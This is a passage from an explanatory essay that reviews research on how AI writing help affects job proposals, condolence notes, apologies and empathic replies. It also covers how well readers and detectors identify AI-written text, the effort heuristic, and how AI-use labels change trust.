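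Access to the button raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, including the many proposals for which people didn't use it. Using it raised tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier proposals had been the most generic gained the most, which narrowed the gap between them and the better writers.

Employers reacted within a month. The link between tailoring and a callback, meaning that the employer opened a private chat with the applicant, fell by 52%, and the link with a job offer disappeared. The link with callbacks fell by 51% among employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the launch, compared with 29% among the rest, perhaps because the recent hirers remembered what proposals used to look like.

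The change also affected people who hadn't used the button. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 70% in proposals written with the tool and by 36% in the others. Some of the others may have been written with ChatGPT, whose use Cui and colleagues couldn't observe. But a worker who still wrote every proposal herself probably got less credit for it too, because employers couldn't be sure that she had.

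Employers deciding whom to contact gave 22% more weight to the platform's reputation score, which reflects past jobs and reviews. This reaction is sensible but hard on newcomers, who have no past jobs to point to.

Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to an interview, a hire or finished work. This conflicts less with Galdin and Silbert's simulation than it seems to. The simulated employers also filled nearly as many jobs as before, but there was a large change in which applicants they chose. Cui and colleagues didn't measure the ability of the people hired, so they could have missed a similar change.

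The two do differ on wages, which fell by 5% in the simulation. One likely reason is that the simulated proposals had lost all their value, while the real ones had kept about half their link with callbacks. Cui and colleagues also followed the market for only five months after the launch. During that time, reputation may have made up for much of what the proposals no longer revealed. Galdin and Silbert's estimates cast some doubt on this, since reputation and other visible facts about applicants explained only about 3% of the differences in the ability that proposals used to signal. But much worse choices by employers would probably have left more jobs unfinished, and that didn't happen.

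Some of the old signal may survive in how people edit a draft. Workers sent more than three-quarters of the tool's drafts within a minute of clicking the button. When a worker took about three minutes longer than they usually did, their chance of an offer was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. But people may take more trouble over jobs that suit them, so this doesn't prove that editing wins jobs.

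### Who gets the bigger boost

On Freelancer.com, the tool helped the weaker writers most. In *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright explain why this matters and when the opposite could happen. In their model, the quality of an application is a sum:

signal = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

In this model, the evaluator wants to know the applicant's expertise but sees only the combined result of expertise and effort. Everybody chooses the same effort, because improving an application takes everybody the same extra work and brings the same reward. The evaluator can therefore allow for effort, but learns nothing from it. Applications are informative because experts produce better ones with the same amount of work, whereas in Galdin and Silbert's model they are informative because abler people put in more work.

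If AI improved every application equally, evaluators could allow for that. But AI helps some applicants more than others, so an evaluator who reads an impressive application can't tell whether the applicant knows a lot or merely got a large boost from AI. How much this matters depends on the covariance between expertise and boost, which is positive if experts tend to get the larger boosts and negative if novices do.

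Let V be the variance of expertise (how widely it is spread), B the variance of the boost, N the variance of the noise and C the covariance of expertise and the boost. Without AI, applications reveal a share V / (V + N) of the variation in expertise. With AI, the share is (V + C)² / [V × (V + B + 2C + N)]. In a made-up example with V = 1, N = 1 and B = 2, applications reveal 50% of the variation without AI.

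| Who gets the larger boost | Covariance | Share of the variation in expertise that applications reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | −0.5 | 8% |
| Neither | 0 | 25% |
| Experts, by a little | 0.5 | 45% |
| Experts, by a lot | 1 | 67% |

Even when AI favours neither experts nor novices, it makes screening worse, because it helps some applicants more than others, which acts like extra noise. Experts have to gain much more than novices before applications reveal more about ability than they did without AI. In theory, screening could also improve if AI helped novices so much that their applications became better than the experts', because evaluators would learn to distrust the best applications. Cowgill and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice.

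They tested the model in 2023 with 343 people who wrote either job applications or pitches to investors. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, for example data science and management consulting. They wrote first without ChatGPT and could then rewrite the text with it. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing read the texts, knowing which ones had been rewritten with ChatGPT, and estimated how likely each writer was to have worked in the field. These readers made about 6,440 estimates.

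With ChatGPT, screening errors rose by 4 to 9%, depending on the measure. The texts got slightly higher ratings for quality and differed less from one another. Evaluators had more trouble telling which writers were experts, although their average estimate of the share of experts was 45% with or without ChatGPT, when the true share was half. They were also willing to pay 6 to 9% more, or a little over $2 per application, for more costly evidence such as a background check or market research.

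The loss of accuracy is real but modest. It is clear in percentage terms, but the average squared error, which compares each estimate with the truth, rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, and chance could explain a difference that small. The evaluators also judged poorly when the writers had no help from ChatGPT. Answering "50%" every time would have given a squared error of 0.25, which is better than they managed. They did learn something from the texts, since across the whole experiment they put the chance of expertise above 60% for 36% of the texts by experts and 32% of those by other writers. But with a gap of only four percentage points, they can't have learned much about who knew the field, even from the unaided texts.

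ChatGPT helped experts more than novices among writers from non-English-speaking countries, such as Mexico, Poland and South Korea, and screening errors fell by roughly 16%, whereas among writers from English-speaking countries it helped novices more, and errors rose by roughly 19%. A second measure of accuracy showed the same pattern, but less clearly.

Cowgill and colleagues suggest that someone with years of experience in education, for example, knows the field's English terms even if her general English is weak. She can therefore tell ChatGPT what she wants and notice its mistakes, while a novice with equally weak English can do neither. Like the informed engineer with poor English, she may have had ability that her difficulty with writing used to hide.

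These results depend on what ChatGPT could do in 2023. A newer model can supply much more of the knowledge, which might help novices most, but it could also do more for an expert who knows what to ask for. Researchers have to measure the covariance again for each kind of work and each generation of models.

### When better writing simply informs

Good writing can help an employer judge applicants in two ways. It may be a sign of ability, or it may just make the facts easier to understand. Software that improves the writing would spoil it as a sign of ability but make the facts clearer. In *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023) tried to find out which matters more.

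An experiment in June and July 2021 included 480,948 people who were joining an online labour market. Half of them, chosen at random, got software that suggested corrections to spelling, grammar, wordy phrases and poor word choices while they wrote the profile that serves as their résumé. The software couldn't write the profile for them. The profiles in this group had fewer errors, and the weakest writers improved most.

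Employers hired the people with the software 8% more often in their first month and paid them 10% more per hour. They rated these workers as highly as the others, gave them at least as many hours and were just as likely to hire them again. If employers had been relying on good prose as a sign of ability, we would expect some of them to have been disappointed by workers who were less able than they seemed. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the clearer profiles helped employers see what the applicants could do.

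Some of the extra hires may have come at the expense of other applicants, so the experiment can't show what would happen if everyone had the software. It does show that helping people write needn't mislead the reader. This fits with Galdin and Silbert's finding that employers cared about tailoring but not about general polish. A freelancer uses one profile for every job, so a well-written profile never showed that she had thought about a particular client's problem. Correcting its grammar removes little evidence and makes her experience easier to follow. By contrast, the button on Freelancer.com produced drafts that made it look as if the freelancer had thought about the client's problem, but most people who used it sent the draft too soon to have thought much about it.

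### Ability, honesty and care

A well-tailored proposal on Freelancer.com is now weaker evidence of ability than it was in 2022. Bad writing in a proposal was never good evidence that the applicant lacked ability. We can't infer much from either finding about whether applicants are honest. In the proposal for the sideways-scrolling website, the worker claims to have looked at the link the client sent. The claim makes the proposal look better tailored whether or not it is true, and no one in these studies checked such claims. A five-star rating wouldn't confirm it either, since a worker who never opened the link could still have built the page well.

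The studies also don't measure the kind of care that matters to someone who receives a personal letter. A freelancer who spends ten minutes on a proposal probably wants the job, and may do it well, without particularly caring about the client. The client is paying for a working website and has little reason to mind.

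## Does effort in a personal message show care?

Someone in mourning usually minds whether the person consoling them cares about them. In February 2023, after a gunman killed three students and injured five at Michigan State University, an office at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College emailed its students about the shooting. Small print at the bottom described the text as a paraphrase from ChatGPT. Two deans and a graduate student had signed the email, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Michigan shooting, one university used ChatGPT to offer help to students* (2023). One of the deans apologised the next day for "poor judgment", and both deans stepped back from their duties in the office during an investigation.

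The email named ChatGPT, so the students can't have been objecting to a deception. The deans hadn't disowned the words either, since the apology reaffirmed their belief in the email's message. If a text belongs to whoever believes it and will answer for it, the email belonged to the deans.

A careless person could have made some of the mistakes in the email Vanderbilt wrote using ChatGPT. It mentioned several "recent Michigan shootings" when there had been one. *Vanderbilt University apologizes for using ChatGPT to pen 'disgusting' email after MSU mass shooting* (The Week) noted that it also didn't tell students where they could go for support. But the people interviewed for the student newspaper in *Peabody EDI Office responds to MSU shooting with email written using ChatGPT* (Perrotta, 2023) mostly had other complaints. Samuel Lu said it was hard to take the message seriously when the sender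 "didn't even take the time" to express genuine feelings. He inferred from the missing effort that the senders didn't care much.

Joseph Sexton thought the email would have been wrong even if ChatGPT had supplied "a single word". His objection can't be about effort, since using ChatGPT for one word saves almost no work. Jackson Davis said that universities always put out empty statements, and he called the email a "mask-off moment", so for him the footnote only confirmed what he already believed. Even a statement that the deans had worked hard on would have given him little evidence of care, because an office whose job includes issuing statements will issue one whether or not anyone there is upset.

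### What an apology has to show

Wojtowicz and DeDeo use apologies to explain what a message can prove about its writer. Detail in an apology shows that the offender understands what went wrong, and the effort put into it shows that the offender values the relationship. Together they give the injured person grounds to expect that the offence won't happen again. A bare "I'm sorry" may not be enough, because the offender has just given the other person a reason for distrust. Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite the psychiatrist Aaron Lazare, who thought an effective apology must identify who wronged whom, acknowledge in detail what happened, recognise the harm, and affirm that the behaviour broke a norm.

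Suppose the friend had promised to read a poem at the father's funeral but didn't turn up. The friend might write, "You had to read it yourself, with no warning, in front of his whole sailing club." That takes twenty seconds to write and shows that the friend understands what the absence did to the daughter. Or the friend might spend an evening writing four pages about feeling dreadful for "missing the service", without mentioning the poem. The daughter could tell from those pages that the friend wants to keep her friendship, but not that the friend knows what to apologise for.

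A language model can produce the four pages in seconds. It has no information about the sailing club, but if the friend types "promised to read at her dad's funeral, didn't show up", it can infer that somebody probably had to step in at short notice and felt exposed. The apology would then show an understanding that the friend may not have.

Wojtowicz and DeDeo seem too strict when they say that an apology which looks easy fails however accurate it is. A short apology is enough from a colleague who forgot to bring the milk, and some people are good at apologising. The daughter has known the friend for years, so she can judge how hard a short, exact apology was for the friend to write. She can also see whether the friend keeps the next promise.

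### When the chatbot is the one apologising

Chatbots also apologise for their own mistakes. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, describe telling Microsoft's Copilot that an answer it had given the other day had cost them $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this was, although it had no details of the mistake and had to ask what the topic had been.

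Magnus and colleagues compare a chatbot's apology with the recorded one that callers hear while waiting for their bank to answer. They call the recording a *rote* apology and contrast it with the philosopher Nick Smith's *categorical* apology, in which the offender accepts responsibility, feels sorrow, commits to reform, and meets nine other conditions. Few human apologies meet all twelve, so Magnus and colleagues need further arguments for their stronger conclusion that chatbots can't apologise at all.

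They argue that an apology needs first-person attitudes, and that a system can't acquire these by repeating other people's uses of "I". That claim depends on what goes on inside models, which is still disputed. Their argument from accountability is more convincing. Someone who accepts an apology treats the offender as able to commit credibly to behaving better, but a chatbot will often begin its next conversation with no trace of the apology. If the developer corrects the fault, the company has reformed rather than the chatbot, and the company could apologise.

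Mallory suggests that users make believe a chatbot is telling them things. Magnus and colleagues consider whether users could also make believe that it is apologising. Pretending can be useful when it leads to facts about the world. For example, people who don't believe in a hunter in the sky still use Orion's belt to find other stars. But pretending that a chatbot is sorry leads only to more pretence about the chatbot. Magnus and colleagues allow one exception. If a chatbot apologised more profusely for worse errors and refused to apologise when it had made no error, users could learn from its apologies how serious an error was.

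A person can still apologise in words that a model drafted. The friend broke the promise, can regret it and can keep the next one. The arguments leave open how much such an apology is worth to the recipient.

### The same reply from a person or a machine

Experiments on comforting messages have usually varied what readers believe about the source. In 2024 Yin, Jia and Wakslak also varied the actual source. Participants described a difficult situation and received a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that could be true or false. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) report in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* that the AI's replies made people feel more heard, but that people felt less heard when any reply was labelled as AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out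 when the labels were accurate, and people felt equally heard by the person and the AI.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, ran nine experiments with 6,282 participants to test whether a reply seems more empathic when people believe a human wrote it. In one experiment, 725 people described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply that they believed came from either an AI or another participant. An AI wrote every reply. People who believed a person had written to them rated the reply 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than those who believed an AI had. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the first group would give a higher rating than a random person from the second about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the belief made no difference.

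Zhao (2025), in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, repeated the experiment with a newer model and 272 people and found a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, though both groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average. The label clearly affected how far people thought the writer shared their feelings and wanted to help, but its effect on whether they felt understood was smaller and could have been due to chance. Rubin and colleagues similarly found that the label mattered most for replies that emphasised shared feeling and care. This makes sense because people can tell from the words whether a reply shows an understanding of their situation, but not whether anyone feels for them.

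In the first three studies by Wenger and colleagues, 543 participants imagined a series of events, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. For each event, they chose whether to receive a reply from a human or an AI, and the replies were accurately labelled. They chose the human 57 to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI's replies as more empathetic and felt more heard when they read them. The gap in ratings was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale in the second study. It shrank to about 0.2 in the third, where the human replies came from trained crisis responders and other writers whom the researchers had selected for quality. People who submitted situations from their own lives also chose human replies more often but rated the AI's higher.

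Participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies, although it had needed only seconds. They were probably judging effort from the text, perhaps from how full and specific it was. Readers can therefore perceive effort even when they know that nobody laboured over the words. Each extra point of perceived effort on a five-point scale went with feeling 1.09 points more heard when a person had written the reply, but only 0.72 points when the AI had. This is a correlation, though, and people who like a reply may assume that it took work.

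All these experiments compare a machine with strangers. Wenger and colleagues' human writers, for example, included students who each wrote forty replies to imaginary people. The daughter wants to know what her friend feels, so experiments that ask people to judge a sender who used AI are more relevant to her.

### How people judge the sender

Glikson and Asscher reported in 2023 that people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the offender had relied heavily on AI to write it. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar made no difference to how authentic the apology seemed.

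Later work has looked at more kinds of message. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* summarises six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett with 3,935 British participants. People thought worse of those who gave tasks to AI, especially love letters, apologies and wedding vows, but the effect was much weaker for computer code and schedules. They saw someone who used AI for a personal message as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. This held even when the sender finished the message themselves, had good reasons for using AI and was open about it.

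In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) asked whether using AI always counts against the sender. They had 280 people imagine organising a neighbourhood event with a friend called John, who then sent a message thanking them, apologising, boasting or blaming them. ChatGPT wrote all the messages, but only half the participants saw a label saying AI had helped. The participants rated John's warmth from 1 to 7.

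| John's message | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Boast | 4.08 | 4.31 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |

The label lowered John's rating by about 0.9 standard deviations when he gave thanks and 1.3 when he apologised, but not when he was unpleasant. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that the label makes any message, kind or unkind, weaker evidence about the sender's character. The results for thanks and apologies support this well. The small rises for boasts and blame could be chance, so the study shows that the label doesn't always lower the sender's rating, but not that it makes a rude message seem kinder.

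In a smaller study, Khadpe and colleagues asked how likely a warm person and a cold person would each be to send the apology. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means a reader can't tell from the message which kind of person sent it. The apology scored 0.75 without the label and 0.50 with it.

When Khadpe and colleagues asked people why John had used AI, about half of the reasons they gave were that he needed help finding the words. Only 9 of the 145 reasons involved disregard for the other person. So people can explain someone's use of AI charitably and still think the message shows less warmth.

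### Less care, or a lesser message?

These findings fit two explanations. Readers may infer that a sender who used AI cares less, or they may value a note less because the sender didn't write it, however much the sender cares.

Khadpe and colleagues' results support the first explanation for judgments about John. But the researchers didn't ask what his messages were worth to the recipient, so the results can't rule out the second. Claessens and colleagues did find that people thought less of the work itself when AI had done it, even if the sender had a good reason for using AI. But a good reason doesn't prove that the sender cares, so participants may still have inferred a lack of care and rated the work lower because of it. The experiments on empathic replies can't separate the two explanations either, because when people believe a reply came from an AI, they believe it had neither a human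 writer nor a human sender who might care.

An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by giving readers other evidence of care. Everyone would read the same condolence note. Half would learn that the friend had written it, and half would learn that a model had drafted it and the friend had approved every word. Within each half, some would also learn that the friend drove through the night to be with the daughter and has rung her every day since. The researchers would ask how much the friend cares and, separately, how much the note is worth to the daughter.

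Suppose that without extra evidence that the friend cares, people value the friend's own note at 8 and the model's at 5. If writing the note personally matters only as evidence of care, the two values should become equal once people are equally sure that the friend cares in both cases. If they are equally sure but still value the model's note lower, at 6, writing it personally also matters for some other reason. Evidence of care is never complete, so the researchers should add it gradually and see whether the gap closes or stops shrinking.

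Another group could read that the friend spent the evening recalling the father and telling the model about him, and that the model then wrote the note. If people valued this note as highly as one the friend wrote, that would mean they wanted the friend's attention rather than the friend's wording. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour mention another reason to value that attention: composing an apology can lead the offender to reflect on what they did.

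The philosopher Davide Battisti argues for something like the second explanation. In an example from *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* (2025), Jamie is arguing with Kia by text message. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT and sends back its replies, which express what Jamie means better than Jamie could. The argument ends, but many people feel Jamie has done something wrong.

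Battisti considers three reasons Kia might mind and finds each incomplete. Secrecy can't be the whole problem, because Kia might still mind if Jamie had been open about it. Lack of effort can't be either, because some people resolve arguments easily and do nothing wrong. The third reason is a lack of commitment, but someone who asks for help because they express themselves badly may be more committed to the relationship. Battisti concludes that partners owe each other some things in person, and that it is up to Kia to recognise whether Jamie's conduct is authentic. Battisti calls this *second-person authenticity*.

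The argument dismisses lack of commitment too quickly. Jamie may be fully committed, but Kia can't distinguish a committed Jamie from one who just wanted the quarrel to end. Either way, Kia has lost evidence of Jamie's commitment and may reasonably mind that.

Battisti is right that some duties can't be delegated. If you pay someone to visit your mother in hospital, you haven't visited her, even if she is sure that you love her. But it doesn't follow that people must write their own apologies. Couples who marry using vows that a church wrote centuries ago still make the promise themselves.

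Lavazza (2025) suggests in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, a reply to Battisti, that someone who writes an apology with a chatbot, and reflects while doing so, may engage more deeply with what they did. Battisti answers in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity* (2025) that this at best postpones the judgment of authenticity. That seems to fit Kia, who would wait to see whether Jamie's behaviour matches the message. But if later behaviour can settle Kia's doubts, much of what the message lacked was evidence after all.

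### Cards, prayers and people who write badly

People have long accepted comfort in words that the sender didn't write. Americans buy billions of greeting cards each year, and a significant share are sympathy cards, according to Everyday Sociology Blog's *When Is Emotion “Real”?* (2026). During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people who couldn't visit the bereaved sent a card because a text message didn't seem enough. Set prayers can be even less personal. Jewish mourners recite the Kaddish, which never mentions death or the person who died, and part of its value is that it is the same for everyone.

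The Vanderbilt email offended people, though a printed card wouldn't have. Givi, Kirk and Hass studied this difference from the sender's side in *Whether it's Valentine's Day notes or emails to loved ones, using AI*. In five experiments, they asked people to imagine sending heartfelt messages, and people felt guiltier about using AI than about writing the messages themselves. They report that people who imagined buying a card with a printed message felt no guilt, because everybody knows that the sender only chose it.

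This explains why people feel guilty when they pass a model's words off as their own, but not the reaction at Vanderbilt, where the email named its source. A sympathy card may be more acceptable because it implies only that somebody thought of the bereaved, went to a shop and posted it, all of which is true. The students expected an email about a shooting, from people who worked with them, to contain those people's own thoughts.

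The card company Moonpig says that more than one in twenty of the cards it sold in Australia over a year included text from its AI tool (ChannelLife Australia, *Australians embrace AI to write heartfelt messages in greeting cards*, 2025). The tool writes the personal message, which people expect to come from the sender.

The University of Michigan's *Most people do not realize when a personal message they receive* describes two experiments with more than 1,300 Americans. Most didn't consider that a personal message might come from AI unless someone told them. A machine-written note will therefore usually comfort its recipient, but if she believes a friend wrote it, some of that comfort depends on a mistake. A machine can also comfort people who don't make that mistake. Wenger and colleagues' participants knew that an AI had written the replies and still felt heard, so a bereaved person could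 knowingly turn to a chatbot for help putting a feeling into words.

Some people also use a model because they care but write badly. Without it, they might send nothing, and the daughter would probably prefer an assisted note to silence. If the friend admits to getting help, the experiments suggest that the daughter will find the note a little less warm, even if she correctly guesses the reason. The friend could instead buy a printed card and add a line about the day on the water. Even if the line is clumsy, she could see from it that the friend remembers that day.

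## Can readers tell who wrote a text and how hard they worked?

Readers can learn something from the work behind a text only if they can tell that somebody did it. The daughter can ask her friend, but most readers can judge only from the text.

Early experiments suggested that readers can't tell from the words alone whether a person or an AI wrote a text. In 2023 Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman published six experiments in which about 4,600 people judged whether a person or a language model had written professional, dating and holiday-rental profiles. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), participants were right 50 to 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They took cues such as contractions and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, though models use both. When the researchers selected AI text with many such cues, participants judged it human more often than text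 that people had written. Porter and Machery (2024) found that readers of poetry did slightly worse than guessing, at 46.6%, and rated the AI's poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

### Readers without practice

The models in those experiments are now out of date, but untrained readers still do badly. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), readers rated news texts from six models as no more machine-like than human-written ones. Their accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 texts but fell after about 30, and tired readers increasingly called everything fake.

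People often write a draft and have a model polish it. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, tested whether readers notice. Each of 214 people saw four unlabelled posts, one as its author had written it before 2020 and three that a model had altered. They were right in 49% of their judgments, wrong in 38% and undecided in the rest. They recognised 67% of the human posts but only 43% of the altered ones, mainly because they tended to assume that a person had written each post.

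These readers did better than chance, calling 43% of the altered posts AI but only 22% of the human ones. Their suspicion roughly doubles the odds that a model was involved, which is far too little to support an accusation. Suppose a teacher with the same error rates marks 100 essays, 20 of which a model has polished. She would suspect about 9 of those 20 and about 18 of the 80 that students wrote unaided, so about two-thirds of her suspicions would be wrong.

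Some readers may decide which text they like and then conclude that a person wrote it. *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026) describes readers who compared human and machine translations of the same passages. In 28 of 30 comparisons, they thought the version they preferred was the human one. All 11 who preferred the machine translation thought it was the human one. One reader preferred the human translation but attributed it to a machine because it contained em dashes.

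### Readers with practice

People who often use language models for their own writing do far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) had such people read 300 non-fiction articles. By majority vote, five of them misjudged only one article, although some of the AI texts had been paraphrased or "humanised" to disguise them. The readers relied heavily on particular words, but also noticed subtler features of the writing.

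Other readers can learn to tell from feedback. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) reports an experiment with 254 Czech speakers, who began with mistaken ideas about how rigid and how readable AI prose is. Those who were told after each answer whether they were right became more accurate and better at judging when they didn't know.

Reading human writing for a living seems to help people spot AI text less than using AI models does. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme how likely it was that AI had written various essays. Given one AI essay and one human essay, an officer would rate the AI essay as more likely to be AI-written about 70% of the time. Of the essays the officers thought were probably AI, about a third were human according to GPTZero, a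 commercial detector.

### What software can tell

Software is now much more accurate than most readers. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked leading language models who had written each of some 36,000 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, each recognised 97% of the documents that AI had written entirely. Gemini wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human documents as AI-written, and Pangram flagged none. In a smaller sample, the best models recognised only about 77 to 81% of human writing that AI had rewritten or polished.

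A detector can also fail when a new model appears. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 models reduce each of 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT to its key points and then write it out again. An earlier version of Pangram flagged only one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta.

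| Who judged | What they judged | AI text they caught | Human text they wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained readers (Joos and colleagues) | Posts that AI had altered | 43% | 22% |
| Five frequent users of models, by majority (Russell and colleagues) | Articles | One error in 300 articles of both kinds | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Desai and colleagues) | Documents wholly by AI | 97% | 0.01% |
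| Pangram 3.3.2 (Nakajima and Mizuno) | Abstracts that AI had rewritten | 20 to 94%, depending on the model | 0.02% |

A flag from a good detector is therefore strong evidence that a model wrote the text, but a clean result may be only weak evidence that a person did. A clean result from the earlier Pangram multiplies the odds that a person wrote the abstract by about 15 if the suspected model is GPT-5, but by only 1.25 if it is Muse-Glimmer.

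Nakajima and Mizuno also trained their own detectors and found that these failed when a new model's vocabulary differed sharply from that of earlier models. They tried running 23 detectors, one for each model, and flagging any abstract that at least one detector flagged. This caught almost every rewrite, but also flagged about one in eight human-written abstracts.

Models can sometimes even name the person who wrote a text. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 conference, whose authors had never been made public, and it named the right reviewer for 55%. Success depends on how much of a person's writing the model is likely to have been trained on. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer for 92% of the stories by people it had rated as very familiar, but it identified fewer than 2% of the writers it had rated as unknown. An editor could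 use this to check some texts credited to famous writers, but it wouldn't help the daughter unless her friend had published a great deal.

None of these tools measures how hard a writer worked. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that classifying a text as machine-like differs from certifying that a particular person wrote it under particular conditions. If the surveyor spends an hour correcting a model's draft, the result may look as machine-made as a page she sent unread. Readers can also see effort where there was none, as when people thought an AI had worked harder on its comforting replies than human writers had on theirs.

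### When people hear how long it took

People tend to rate a work more highly when they believe it took longer to make. Psychologists call this the effort heuristic. Justin Kruger and colleagues tested it in *The effort heuristic* (2004) by giving people a poem and telling some that the poet had spent 4 hours on it and others 18. Those told 18 hours liked the poem more, thought it was better and expected a magazine to pay more for it.

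In a second experiment, people compared two abstract paintings by the same artist. Half heard that the first had taken 4 hours and the second 26, and half heard the reverse. Each group tended to prefer the painting it believed had taken longer. The supposed hours influenced people who considered themselves art experts as much as everyone else. In a third experiment, with pictures of medieval armour, they mattered more when the picture was blurred.

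Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments. They replicated the result for paintings but not the one for the poem, and a revised version with new participants gave mixed results. The evidence is therefore weakest for writing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, report an "effort-derogation effect" for amateur drawings, the opposite of the usual pattern.

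These experiments show that beliefs about effort can change people's judgment, but they can't show that effort improves quality, because everyone in the first experiment read the same poem. To find out whether more work makes better poems, researchers would have to vary how long poets actually worked, then have judges rate the poems without knowing how long each one took.

*Work More, Then Feel More* describes an experiment with advertising slogans. People who had to put more effort into their slogan rated it 4.84 on average, against 3.95 for those who had put in less. Independent judges rated the two groups' slogans almost the same, at 2.54 and 2.48 out of 7, though with only 35 slogans the experiment could have missed a modest improvement. By contrast, Galdin and Silbert found that before ChatGPT, freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tended to write a better one. Effort can improve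 a text, but readers who like a text more after hearing how long it took are responding to that information, not to an improvement they noticed.

Judging a work by the time spent on it is sometimes reasonable. Someone looking at a blurred picture of a breastplate can't see how well the smith made it, so the reported hours are useful evidence if they are accurate. A reader who can judge a poem directly has less reason to rely on the time spent. Anyone can also claim to have spent 18 hours on a poem, so a stated time is weak evidence unless somebody can check it.

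### What an AI label changes

*Human-made vs. AI-generated* argues that labels affect people because people infer from them how much labour went into a work. A label may also change what people think of the person who used the AI. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trust someone less after learning that they used AI for a task. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people (Schilke and Reimann, *Being honest about using AI can backfire on your credibility*, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% (University of Arizona, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*). Trust also fell among people who often used AI themselves. It made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann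 attribute the loss of trust to people seeing the use of AI as less legitimate.

Labels seem to have much less effect on whether an argument persuades. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI label also made no clear difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it, though nearly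 95% of those who saw the label believed it.

Both results can be true because the experiments measured different things. Gallegos and colleagues' readers could weigh the reasons on the page without relying on whoever had written them. A student whose professor used AI for grading wants to know whether the professor read the essay, and can't tell from the comments. Also, in the persuasion experiment, the AI was simply the author, while Schilke and Reimann's participants learned that a person had handed over work that others might have expected them to do. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one experiment that found both effects. Learning that AI had written some advice made people think the source less competent, but didn't lower their rating of the advice or their willingness to use it.

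Labels can still weaken persuasion in some cases. In one experiment covered by the same survey, people found identical arguments less persuasive when they believed AI had written them, especially compared with when they believed a human expert had. Gallegos and colleagues tested evidence-based messages about policies on which few people had firm views, and a label might matter more for a personal story. Their results also don't rule out that an AI label reduces persuasion by up to about three points, and older readers were less persuaded by messages labelled as AI-written than by those labelled as human-written. In news, the effect on trust depends on how much detail the disclosure gives, according to *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026).

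Writers have a reason to hide their use of AI because disclosing it counts against them. In a study by Joos and colleagues, readers saw no labels and trusted AI-altered posts as much as human ones. They rated posts as more trustworthy when the model had been told to add a new idea than when it had only been told to refine the post, though the post's author hadn't supplied or checked the idea.

Schilke and Reimann say in an article for the University of Arizona that people seem to lose more trust when their use of AI is exposed later than when they disclose it. If a writer would lose 20 points of trust by disclosing and 35 by being exposed, and cares only about trust, they will hide the AI's help when the chance of exposure is below 57%. With readers who catch 43% of altered texts, a writer who hides it loses 15 points on average, which is less than the 20 lost by disclosing. If readers use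 a detector that catches 97%, the average loss rises to 34 points, and the writer does better to disclose.

### Whose effort goes unseen

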